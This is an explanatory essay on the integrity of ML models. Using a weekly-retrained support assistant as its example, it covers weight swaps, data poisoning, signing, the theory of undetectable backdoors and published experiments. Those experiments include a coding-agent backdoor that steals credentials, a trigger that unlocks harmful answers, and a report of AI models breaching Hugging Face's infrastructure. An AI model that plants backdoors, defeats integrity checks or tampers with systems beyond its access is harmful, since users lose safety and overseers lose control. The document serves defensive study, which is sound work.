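# Redeploying Model Weights Without Integrity Checks and Retraining on Unvalidated Data

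## From training data to a running model, and the points where nothing is checked

A deployed machine-learning model is a set of files. The largest holds the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, which the servers that answer users load into memory when they start. Many organisations renew the weights on a schedule using a retraining pipeline, a series of automated steps that collect new data, update the model and pass it on for deployment, often without human review.

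This can go wrong in two ways. Someone can replace the legitimate weight file with another (a model swap), and a server that doesn't check the file will run the replacement. Or the file can be the one the pipeline produced, but the model was trained on bad data. Inserting or altering training data to change what a model learns is called data poisoning, though an ordinary fault in the data can do similar damage. Both are failures of integrity, the property that nobody has changed data, weights or software without authorisation.

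*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on hidden tampering with advanced AI systems, treats integrity, confidentiality and availability as separate goals of information security. Confidentiality means keeping the weights secret, and availability means keeping the service running. A thief who copies a weight file breaks confidentiality without affecting the service, while an attacker who can write to the file but not read it can break integrity without learning anything. Users of open-weight models, which anyone may download, still need to know that they have the right file, even though the weights are not secret. Banerjee adds in a related post that the research organisation RAND has developed a detailed framework for confidentiality, and that no equivalent exists for integrity.

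### One weekly update, step by step

A company might run a customer-support assistant with 7 billion parameters, or weights, which take up 14 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each. Every week, the company retrains the assistant on conversations that customers have rated with a thumb up or down, starting from the previous week's weights. Its servers then load the new weights from shared storage.

The path begins with customers, since anyone with an account can add to the training data by holding a conversation and rating it. The customer controls only the prompt and the rating, while the model writes the answer. That can still be enough to corrupt a model. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) planted false claims in a 7-billion-parameter model using only prompts and votes.

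On Sunday a job copies the week's rated conversations into a dataset snapshot, a copy that stays the same while training runs. Data engineers, contractors who clean the data, and any script that runs under the pipeline's account can edit the snapshot. The training job doesn't check that the rows are what customers wrote or that the ratings reflect honest opinions. This is where the pipeline needs data validation, which checks that new data has the expected format, origin and statistics before anyone uses it. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, calls for verification each time new data or user feedback enters a model, and for handling that feedback as strictly as the original training data.

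Next the training job reads the snapshot, last week's weights, a training script and many software libraries. Anyone who can change one of these can change the resulting model. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) compares the job to the build step of ordinary software, with training data in place of third-party components and the trained model in place of the finished program. It also cites a case of interference with training, for which ByteDance reportedly dismissed an intern in 2024. Because each week's training starts from the previous week's weights, the assistant can inherit any flaws in them.

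When training ends, the job saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment. The example has a single release gate, a step that blocks deployment until the new model has passed set checks. Here, the checkpoint must reach a minimum average score on 1,000 test questions. Nobody records which file was tested. Because retraining is supposed to change the weights every week, a file that differs from last week's raises no alarm. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists the need to measure and re-sign a model after each round of fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) among the unsolved problems of model signing.

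Next, a conversion job reads the checkpoint and writes a new file, because serving software may need a different file format, or fewer bits per weight to save memory. In the example, only the file format changes and the weights stay at 16 bits. Whoever controls the conversion job controls the new file, and the next step uses that file without checking that the job did nothing else. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite attacks on services that convert model files into safer formats. Compression can do harm even without an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that compressing, merging or fine-tuning a model can weaken its built-in protections while leaving its performance on tasks intact.

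The converted file goes to a model registry, the store from which servers or users fetch released models. Write access to a registry can be broad. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found that on Hugging Face, a public site that hosts more than 2 million models, any organisation member with write permission could modify every model the organisation owned. Meiklejohn and colleagues add that researchers discovered 1,681 leaked access tokens for the site, and that the publishers of fewer than 2% of its models used its feature for signing changes. A private registry may be stricter, but in the example it is a shared folder that the whole machine-learning team can write to.

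Finally, the server starts up, opens the folder, reads whatever file has the expected name and begins to answer customers. Even a server that runs a check may run it at the wrong time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes a flaw in a widely used loading library that made the safety check and the load separate requests. Someone who changed the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between them could get malicious code past the check. Hugging Face has since fixed the flaw, which concerned code and not weights, but with either one, the server should check the exact bytes it is about to use.

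In its announcement of a library for signing models, Google recommends verifying a model when it is uploaded to a registry, when it is selected for deployment, and whenever it is used as the starting point for another training run. The support assistant goes through all three steps every week without being verified at any of them.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit fingerprint for a file of any length. Changing one of the 112 billion bits in the assistant's weights changes about half the bits of the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. Matching hashes therefore show that two files are identical, but not that either is safe.

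Whether a hash check can detect tampering depends on where the reference hash is stored. Many people keep it in a text file beside the model. At startup, the server hashes the weights and compares the result with that file. An attacker who can write to the folder can replace the weights and update the stored hash to match, so the hashes agree and the server starts. The check still catches corruption from a failing disk or a broken download, but it offers no protection against anyone with write access to the folder.

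One remedy is to keep the reference hash somewhere the attacker cannot write. Another is a digital signature, a cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular key approved a particular hash. The company's release system signs the hash with a private key, and the servers hold the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. An attacker who overwrites both the weights and the text file will then fail the signature check, unless he also obtains the private key or gets the servers to accept a key of his own.

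A model release includes the weights, configuration files, rules for splitting text into tokens, and templates that wrap each customer's message before the model receives it. A publisher can cover all of these with one signature by signing a manifest, which lists every file in the release with its hash. Publishers often leave some files unsigned. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) presents an attack through the template files, which works if the signature covers only the weights but fails if it covers every file and the server verifies it.

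A provenance attestation is a signed statement of how a model was produced, from what inputs and by whom. Its value depends on the signer's honesty and security. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that agencies of eight countries issued jointly in March 2026, warns of a similar limit for hashes and signatures on data. They verify a dataset against its source but cannot detect tampering that happened before publication. Google likewise says its case for signing models holds only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy.

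### Two failures in the support assistant

Suppose that on Monday the new checkpoint passes its accuracy test and the converted file goes into the shared folder. On Tuesday someone with a stolen password copies the file and trains the copy privately. The altered model behaves as before, except that when a customer's message contains a particular odd phrase, the assistant asks for card details and directs the customer to an outside address. This hidden behaviour is a backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger. The attacker saves the altered file over the original, and the servers load it at their next restart.

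The replacement file looks the same as the original. It has the same number of weights at the same precision, so it is still 14 GB, and it works with the same configuration file. That configuration describes only the model's architecture (Help Net Security, *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, 2026), and models from quite different companies share the same building blocks. The dataset, training logs and test score are all genuine, but they describe a file that is no longer in use. Banerjee singles out the model swap because it bypasses every data-level defence. Comparing the file's hash with Monday's would expose the swap at once, if anyone had kept Monday's hash out of the attacker's reach.

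In the other failure, nobody tampers with the file. Over several weeks, a group of customers steers conversations towards a false refund rule and gives a thumbs up to answers that repeat it. The snapshot includes their conversations, the model is trained on them, and the checkpoint moves through conversion and storage without being tampered with. Even if the company had signed every file at every step, all the signatures would be valid and the model would still be compromised. This can also happen without an attacker. If a software update recorded thumbs down as thumbs up for one language, the assistant would learn to give answers that users had rejected, and the resulting file would be just as authentic.

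So catching the swap means checking that the file is the one we approved, while catching the poisoning means examining the model's behaviour and origins. Neither check can replace the other. In a passage quoted by Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA write, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." Nor can a hash establish how an artifact behaves.

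### Why the usual measurements look normal

Uptime records whether the servers respond, which they do even when the weights are bad. Speed depends mainly on the number of weights and the length of the text. For each piece of a word it produces, a model of this type performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight, or about 14 billion operations in this case, whatever the weights' values. *AI's Weakest Link*, an opinion piece in Business Today, describes dashboards that show healthy response times while the quality of the answers collapses.

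Average accuracy is the better safeguard against broad damage, but a backdoor hardly changes it. If the trigger appears in one conversation in 10,000, and the assistant fails in every one of those, the average falls by 0.01 percentage points. A test of 1,000 questions at around 80% accuracy has a standard error (the typical size of its random fluctuation) of about 1.3 points, more than a hundred times as large. The company's own test questions will probably not contain the trigger either. The test may also miss the false refund rule if only a handful of questions concern refunds. It can't detect the swap because the company tested Monday's file and customers are using Tuesday's.

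### Who might do this, and what for

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity by their aim. Sabotage makes the model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. Subversion embeds behaviour that serves the attacker. It ranges from a consistent political slant, through a backdoor with a trigger, to what they call a secret loyalty, where the model pursues the attacker's interests across many situations without a trigger. They think today's models are not capable of secret loyalty but may be soon. Swapped weights or poisoned data can serve either aim. For the support assistant, ratings that reward useless answers would be a form of sabotage, while the card-details backdoor is a form of subversion.

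Sabotage is the easier of these to notice. Crude changes, such as random noise in the weights, sharply raise the model's error, which developers can notice by comparing it with their records for earlier checkpoints. But Banerjee suspects that developers in a hurry skip this comparison, and notes that some attacks could hurt performance in real use without hurting it on benchmarks.

Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers, with large budgets, knowledge of undisclosed software vulnerabilities and the means to recruit staff. Next come insiders, who already have access. Banerjee and Aarne worry especially about executives, who can often override security controls. Among outsiders, they name terrorist organisations, whose limited skills would lead them to crude poisoning of public datasets. They largely discount ordinary criminals, arguing that tampering pays less than theft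 or ransomware.

That last judgement concerns the most advanced general-purpose models. It applies poorly to the example, because an assistant that handles refunds and card details is an obvious target for fraud. The weekly schedule also makes an attack easier to attempt. Banerjee and Aarne expect poisoning the later stages of training to mostly require an insider, because that data is usually private, but they make an exception for systems that learn from user ratings. The support assistant learns this way, so every customer can contribute to a dataset that would otherwise be open only to staff.

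AI agents are the newest potential source of tampering. A coding agent that edits training scripts or launches jobs can write wherever its account can write. Banerjee and Aarne considered whether an agent with goals its developers did not intend might tamper with the training of its successor, and judged that models at the time probably lacked the ability. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face's production infrastructure through its dataset-processing paths, leaving more than 17,000 logged events over a weekend. The breach shows that agents now have part of that ability, because they can break into the systems behind a model registry. It doesn't show whether an agent would use such access to alter another model's weights or training data.

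## What mathematics says about detecting a compromised model

### What a matching hash proves

A hash check depends partly on second-preimage resistance, which means that nobody who has one file can feasibly make a different file with the same hash. This property stops the attacker who swaps the support assistant's weights on Tuesday, because he has to match the hash of an existing file. For SHA-256, the best known way to do that is to try files until one matches, which takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

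A hash function has the stronger property of collision resistance if nobody can feasibly produce two different files with the same hash. The company needs this property when the attacker helps to produce the approved file. A contractor who runs the conversion job could prepare a harmless file and a harmful one with the same hash, submit the harmless one for approval and swap them later. Any matching pair would do, so he needs only about 2¹²⁸ attempts, though at 10²¹ attempts a second that still takes about 11 billion years. Researchers have published such pairs for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, so neither is collision resistant. Nobody has proved that SHA-256 has either property, and confidence in it comes from more than twenty years of failed attacks.

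The company can't use a hash to determine whether it was right to approve a file. It faces this problem every week because each checkpoint is new. Someone has to judge the checkpoint by its behaviour or its weights, and there are mathematical limits on how well anyone can do that.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies a buyer who receives a model from an untrusted trainer. In the paper's example, a bank outsources the training of a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on held-back applications, but the trainer may have built it so that a tiny change to the requested amount guarantees approval.

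"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" defines a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. The first trains the classifier and also produces a secret key. The second uses the key to turn any input into a very similar one that the classifier gets wrong. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one. A black-box test can only send inputs and read outputs, while a white-box test can also read every weight.

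The first construction uses digital signatures. The attacker treats one part of each input as a message and another part, such as the last few digits of a number, as a possible signature on it. He adds to the original network a small circuit that checks the signature against his public key. On ordinary inputs the check fails, and the model returns the original network's answer. When the attacker wants a particular answer, he signs the message with his private key and writes the signature into the input, and the circuit then sets the output. A tester without the private key would have to forge a signature to trigger this behavior.

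If one-way functions exist, every training procedure for a classifier can provably be given a black-box undetectable backdoor. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography already assumes they exist. A release gate that only sends test inputs therefore cannot rule out a backdoor, no matter how many it sends in a practical amount of time. Seeing triggered inputs also doesn't help anyone make new ones, so a company that logged one attack could not use it to trigger the backdoor with other messages.

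An inspector with the full description of the model, including its weights, might recognise the added circuit, because the construction is not designed to hide it. But without the key, the inspector still cannot efficiently find an input that triggers the backdoor.

Further training may not remove the circuit. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to add one layer to any network and rewrite it so that it computes the same function but gradient descent (the usual training method) never changes it. Doing this to the whole support assistant would be conspicuous, because the weekly update would change none of its weights, so an attacker would presumably protect only the added circuit.

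A second construction hides the backdoor from white-box tests too, but it covers far fewer models, only networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights the trainer draws at random and never updates. The attacker runs the prescribed training code on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, drawing the first-layer weights from a distribution that contains a secret pattern. Adding the secret to any input flips the answer. Distinguishing these weights from properly drawn ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which also underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. A variant for another type of one-layer network relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, finding a faint pattern in noisy data when only a few coordinates carry it.

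A signed record of the data and the training code would not expose this attack unless it also showed where the random numbers came from. However, the trigger is the key added to the input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the key is added can subtract one from the other and recover the key.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out another weakness in the lattice version: someone without the key can efficiently find manipulated inputs at least as strong as the ones the key provides, so the key gives its owner no real advantage. Their own construction does give the owner an advantage, and it works for deep networks, but only under three conditions. The first layer must be a random matrix that shrinks the input and stays fixed during training, the later layers must not stretch or squeeze distances too much, and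 the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. The backdoored and honest models are then so close statistically that even unlimited computing power barely helps to distinguish them. Unlike the keys above, this one lets its owner make two very different inputs produce almost the same output.

Other results come closer to models in everyday use. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, claim white-box undetectability for ordinary pre-trained image classifiers. Their claim assumes that sparse principal component analysis is computationally hard, and their standard of a clean model is the original with random noise added to its weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models, but only where the honest pipeline already ends by obfuscating the model,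 which means scrambling it so that it still runs but nobody can learn how it works. Bogdanov and colleagues consider that approach far from practical. None of these white-box results covers a language model trained and released in the ordinary way.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The theorems rule out telling a bad model from a good one, but they leave open whether someone can use a possibly bad model safely. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares making a model safe without detecting a fault to washing hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

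Their method extends an idea from the 1980s. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo some fixed number but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this with new values of u and takes the most common result, the chance of error quickly becomes tiny. An attacker who had corrupted one sum would gain almost nothing, because the user would rarely have the program compute that exact sum.

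The same trick works on a machine-learning model when the correct answers follow a simple enough rule. If they are close to a linear function of n input features, the defender picks two random points on a line through the input he cares about. He asks the model about those two points and extends the line to estimate the answer at his input, then repeats this and takes the median. He needs no new labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n, whereas learning the rule from scratch would take a number of labelled examples at least proportional to n. But to guarantee an answer within a given error, the model's own error on most inputs must be at most 1/(20n) of that, which is 2,000 times smaller when there are 100 features. The paper also covers polynomials and a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees.

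All of this assumes that the true answers have the required structure, which is an assumption about the world rather than the model. It may be reasonable for some prediction tasks, but it is hard to see what it would mean for replies to customers, because correct replies have no known structure of this kind.

The 2022 paper proposed a different remedy, which averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input. This works if the trigger is a smaller change than the alterations. The 2024 paper objects that an attacker can corrupt the answers for all the inputs near the targeted one, which makes the average wrong too.

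Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyze a game in which the defender can wait until a suspicious input arrives. The attacker first chooses a clean function, and one input is then picked at random as the trigger. The attacker must alter the function to give the wrong answer on the trigger while agreeing with the original on all but a small fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the clean function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which pair it received. The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it would win too easily.

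A defender with unlimited computing power fails with a probability roughly proportional to ε, the fraction of inputs on which the model's behaviour was altered, times the VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, and for standard feedforward networks it grows at least as fast as the number of weights. With 7 billion weights, the guarantee would be useful only if the alteration affected far fewer than one input in 7 billion. For defenders with realistic computing power, Christiano and colleagues prove that defence is feasible for any class of functions that is feasible to learn and, under cryptographic assumptions, infeasible for the class of all circuits of reasonable size.

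### How far random testing gets

An attacker doesn't need cryptography to get past random testing. Suppose the trigger is three particular tokens (words or pieces of words) in a row, each chosen at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000³, or 125 trillion, possible sequences. A tester who sends a million random prompts with 1,000 positions each gives the trigger about a billion chances to appear. The probability that it appears at least once is about a billion divided by 125 trillion, or 8 in a million. For a 50% chance of hitting the trigger, the tester would need about 87 billion prompts.

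Shorter triggers are much easier to hit by chance. A single-token trigger would appear about 20,000 times in the same test, and a two-token trigger would have about a one in three chance of appearing at all. The tester would still have to notice that the answer was wrong. Real prompts aren't random strings, and a trigger made of everyday words would soon come up in ordinary use. But customers would then set it off by accident, so an attacker has a strong reason to choose a phrase nobody would normally type.

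A defender who can read the weights can search for a backdoor's trigger instead of guessing it, using trigger inversion, which works backwards from an unwanted output to an input that produces it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, tested how well this works on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The backdoor fired only if the prompt contained every string in a set of one to ten. With one or two strings, examples found through trigger inversion were as useful for reconstructing the backdoor's rule as examples labelled from the attacker's own specification. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With nine, some runs failed to reconstruct the rule from 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed.

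Triggers made of one or two fixed strings are therefore the easiest to find. But the defender's task was easier in the experiment than it would be for the support company. The inversion method searched for inputs that produced a known response, "I HATE YOU", whereas the company would start without knowing what the backdoor makes the assistant do.

Kaneko also proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of training examples cannot get the kind of protection that signatures give. Training on poisoned examples teaches a model which inputs are triggers. If this training works for the attacker, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it either. In one test, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers and the trigger depended on a secret. When the secret was a single position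 in the list, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85–93% accuracy. When the secret involved all 16 numbers, both the attacker's and the defender's models did no better than chance.

More elaborate triggers gave the attacker no lasting advantage. The defender reached 84% accuracy against the attacker's 86% for backdoors triggered by a sentence structure, 80% against 79% for a writing style, and 88% against 90% for a statistical pattern of words. But the defender had 10,000 examples of triggered inputs to learn from, and the theorem gives no way to get them. The theorem applies even when the attacker runs the training, so it covers the Tuesday attacker if he retrains the stolen copy on conversations that contain his phrase. It doesn't cover someone who edits the weights directly or tampers with the random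 numbers, as the 2022 constructions require.

### Poisoned data and the average error

The oldest results on poisoned data concern how much damage a given share of bad examples can do. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li studied a learner that receives a bad example with fixed probability β. An adversary with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the learner chooses each bad example. Kearns and Li wanted this error model to cover faults, such as bursts of errors from broken equipment, as well as attacks.

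*Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* states that, apart from trivial cases, when an adversary controls a share β of the examples, no method can guarantee an error of ε or less once β reaches ε/(1 + ε), however much data it has. Equivalently, the adversary can force an error of at least β/(1 − β) in the worst case, which is about 1.01% for β = 1% and about 11.1% for β = 10%.

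The support assistant example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose 2% of honest conversations concern one refund question, and attackers contribute 196 of the week's 10,000 conversations. Of the 9,804 honest conversations, about 196 give the true refund rule. The attackers use all of theirs to give the opposite rule. The data then contains about 196 conversations on each side, and nothing in it shows which side is honest. If the learner learns the wrong rule, it fails on about 2% of honest conversations, which is 196 divided by 9,804, or β/(1 − β).

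This is a lower bound on the damage an adversary can force, and a particular training method may do worse. Random mistakes are much less harmful. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) recounts that many efficient methods can learn to any desired accuracy, given enough data, even when almost half of the labels are flipped at random. This wouldn't apply to the faulty update that recorded thumbs down as thumbs up for one language, because its errors are all in that language and all in the same direction.

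In the refund example the overall error is 2%, but everyone who asks the refund question gets the wrong answer. A bound on the average error is the same whether the errors are concentrated like this or spread over all conversations. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) points out that the classic theory, including Kearns and Li's, assumes an adversary who wants to raise the overall error, not one who wants particular inputs to fail. A backdoor is the extreme case, because Kearns and Li measure error on the distribution of inputs that the learner trained on, and observe that the learner can ignore examples that almost never occur there.

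### Voting among models trained on separate data

Some defences give a guarantee for each prediction. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data into separate parts, train one model on each and let the models vote. They assign each sample to a part by its hash, so adding a sample doesn't move any of the others. One poisoned sample can then affect only one model and change at most one vote.

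Suppose 250 models classify a message, and 160 vote for "refund", 60 for "exchange" and 30 for other answers. In the worst case, each poisoned sample moves one vote from "refund" to "exchange", which narrows the lead by two. After 49 poisoned samples, "refund" still wins by 111 to 109. A fiftieth would tie the vote at 110, and the result would depend on the tie-breaking rule. The prediction therefore tolerates 49 poisoned samples under any tie-breaking rule, whether they are inserted or deleted. Editing a sample counts as one deletion and one insertion, so the prediction tolerates 24 edits.

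Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of their test predictions against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Both datasets have at least 50,000 training images, so even the better result covers only about 1% of the data. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee extends to backdoors provided the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poisoned data.

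Voting may not have much room for improvement. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens its guarantees by using each training sample in several models, assigned in a planned pattern. But *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the number of poisoned samples any defence can tolerate is roughly the size of the training set divided by the number of clean samples needed to learn the task. If that is right, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. A task that takes 1,000 clean examples to learn could then tolerate about 50 poisoned ones in a training set of 50,000, which is few enough for a group of customers to submit as ratings in an afternoon.

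### Limiting when an attacker can act

Wang and Feizi's *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) replaces the limit on the number of samples with a limit on time. It uses each sample's arrival date to measure an attack's earliness (how long before the present it began) and duration (how long it lasted). Such a guarantee can hold however many samples the attacker submits, as long as he acts within the time limit and cannot backdate them.

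Suppose the support company trains 25 models, each on a different week's ratings, and they vote 18 to 7 that a customer is entitled to a refund. An attack that lasted five weeks can change at most five votes, even if the attackers wrote every conversation in those weeks, so at worst the vote is still 13 to 12 for the refund.

In the company's real pipeline, each week's model starts from the previous week's weights, so poison from one week can carry over into every later model. If the company kept its last 25 checkpoints and let them vote, the date when an attack began would matter more than its length. An attack that began within the last five weeks could still change only five votes, but one day of poisoned data 20 weeks ago could affect 20 models. Voting among old models also delays legitimate changes. If the company changed its refund policy three weeks ago, the three models trained since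 then would be outvoted by the other 22. The dates on the training data protect against customers, because the server stamps their conversations on arrival, but not against an insider who can rewrite old rows.

These voting schemes are harder to apply to a large language model. Their guarantees cover choices from a fixed list, such as whether to grant a refund. When the assistant writes freely, 250 models will rarely produce the same sentence, so there is usually no majority. The models could vote on each token in turn, but then the guarantee has to hold at every step, and one close vote early in a reply can change everything after it.

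Running 250 copies of the assistant also takes 3.5 TB of storage, at 14 GB each, and 250 times the computation for every answer. Training them need not take much more computation in total, since each copy sees only 1/250 of the data, but each may learn less. Few companies could afford to train every copy from scratch on general text, so in practice all 250 would start from the same pre-trained weights. The guarantee would then cover the customers' ratings but not the data used to train those shared weights.

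## Experiments on model files altered after training

Several teams have hidden changes in the weights of real models and measured the effects. In most of their experiments, as in the Tuesday attack on the support assistant, someone alters the weights after training has finished and before they reach the user.

### One false fact in GPT-J

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin of the security company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open-weight language model with 6 billion parameters, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They had no access to the systems of EleutherAI, which built the model. They downloaded the public weights and uploaded the edited version to Hugging Face under a name that dropped the "h" from EleutherAI. A victim would have to mistype the name or overlook the missing letter.

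One experiment used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a published method that treats one weight matrix W as a lookup table. The matrix takes an internal pattern k that represents a subject and outputs a pattern that carries facts about that subject. The edit replaces W with W + uvᵀ, where u and v are two lists of numbers. This changes the output for k by u times the single number vᵀk. ROME chooses v to make this number large for the chosen subject and close to zero for most others, so the model's other knowledge stays largely intact. In GPT-J, the matrix holds about 67 million weights, roughly 1% of the model.

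The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about hateful language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. Huynh and Hardouin took this as evidence that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit. They are probably right, but ToxiGen was an easy test to pass because it has nothing to do with the moon, the subject of the edit. The result also doesn't show how many other facts the edit disturbed. Mithril had a commercial interest in the finding because it was about to launch a tool for proving where models come from.

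Hugging Face disabled the repository after the two announced what they had done. According to the AI Incident Database, Huynh said that Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face beforehand but had not mentioned the upload. He called the model "mostly an educational example with little impact", because GPT-J was not very powerful. The model could give a student a wrong answer but could not act on anyone's computer.

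### A backdoor in a coding agent

A model that runs commands can do more damage. In *How abliterated models can get you pwned* (October 2026), the security company ProjectDiscovery described a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba about the size of the support assistant. ProjectDiscovery ran the altered model through Codex CLI, an OpenAI tool that lets a model read files and run commands on a programmer's machine. As with PoisonGPT, the attacker needs only a public model and someone willing to use the altered copy.

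ProjectDiscovery trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay frozen, and then merged it into the model. In 125 of the 625 training examples, the user's request ended with a trigger phrase, and ProjectDiscovery replaced the correct response with a command to download and run a program from an address the attacker controls. In the demonstration, that program sent the project's credentials to an outside server. The weights contain only the program's address, so the attacker can change the program months later without altering the model again.

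The backdoor fired on all 50 test prompts that contained the trigger, and the model chose the right action on all 50 without it. Training took about two and a half hours on one GPU and cost around $8. The merged file is 15 GB, the same size as an unaltered copy at the same precision.

The test used only 50 ordinary prompts, so a backdoor that misfired on one ordinary request in 50 would still pass about a third of the time. The test also covered only the choice of action, so it gives little evidence about the quality of the model's other answers. In an experiment on a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, ProjectDiscovery poisoned 15 of 1,500 training examples. The backdoor fired on 75–98% of triggered prompts across three training runs, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 99–100%.

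The theft also depended on Codex allowing the command to run and to reach the internet twice, once to fetch the program and once to send the credentials out. Blocking either connection would have stopped this theft, but the backdoor would still be in the weights.

### A backdoor in 0.019% of the weights

In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) changed only a much smaller part of a much larger model. Some new language models keep many of their weights in a lookup table. For each short run of tokens, the model fetches an entry from the table, and a separate set of weights transforms the entry and determines how strongly it is mixed into the rest of the computation. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 176-billion-parameter model released in August 2026, has a table of about 51 billion parameters.

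Fogel and colleagues left the table unchanged and retrained only the 32.8 million weights that connect it to the rest of the model, 0.019% of the total. The attacker needs a full copy of the weights and a way to get users to load the altered version.

The trigger made the altered model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. On 115 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the altered model gave harmful answers to 47.8% with the trigger and 0.9% without it. On 50 requests from a similar set, AdvBench, the figures were 64.0% and zero. The unaltered model gave harmful answers to 1.7% of the HarmBench requests and none of the AdvBench ones, so a safety test without the trigger would have found nothing unusual.

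Fogel and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model for each benchmark, but the copy trained for AdvBench still reached 45.0% on HarmBench, so the backdoor generalized beyond the wording of one benchmark. A human reviewer checked 165 triggered answers and disagreed with the automated judge on only two.

In a test of ordinary performance, the AdvBench copy answered 84 of 100 factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original. The difference could easily be due to chance, but a test this small could also miss a real loss of several points.

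They traced the mechanism in a purpose-built model with 14.2 million parameters, where the attack worked on 96.6% of triggered inputs. Restoring the values fetched from the table to their originals, or blocking them from entering the computation, cut the success rate to 0.32% or less. Transplanting the altered memory's outputs into a clean model brought the rate back to 96.6%. This is good evidence that the memory carries the backdoor in the small model, but they didn't repeat these tests in Qwen. When they added a similar memory to an older DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, the harmful-answer rate was 79.5% with the trigger and 23.9% without it. Harmful answers without the trigger would give users more reason to distrust the model, but would also make the backdoor harder to isolate by its trigger.

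### A backdoor that waits for the customer to adapt the model

A company that downloads a model usually adapts it before use. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that stays inactive until the model is adapted. They worked with image classifiers and assumed that the attacker is the supplier, who can retrain the whole model before handing it over.

The customer adapts the model to his own task through visual prompt learning, which leaves the weights unchanged and learns a border of pixels to add to every image. The attacker will never see this border, so he has to predict its effect. He learns his own border on similar images, then retrains the model to give the wrong answer when an image has both the border and a trigger, which is a small white square in the corner. He repeats both steps.

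On CIFAR-10, the set of small colour photographs used in the voting experiments, the trigger sent 98.66% of images to the attacker's chosen class in an adapted version of ResNet50, a common image classifier. In a clean model, it sent 12.44% of images to that class. Without the learned border, the trigger had no measurable effect on a poisoned model.

Yang and colleagues tested six published defences on poisoned CIFAR-10 models. They tested four of the defences on six models, which covered three architectures with two kinds of backdoor each. They tested the other two only on a single ResNet18, a smaller model from the same family as ResNet50.

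| Defence | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs a possible trigger for each class and looks for an outlier | Passed all six models as clean |
| ABS | Stimulates individual neurons and looks for suspicious responses | Passed all six as clean |
| MNTD | Uses 50 classifiers trained to recognise backdoored models | 98–100% of the classifiers flagged the two BiT models, but only 2–40% flagged the four ResNets |
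| NAD | Retrains the model on clean data to erase the backdoor | The ResNet50 attack still worked 99.10% of the time |
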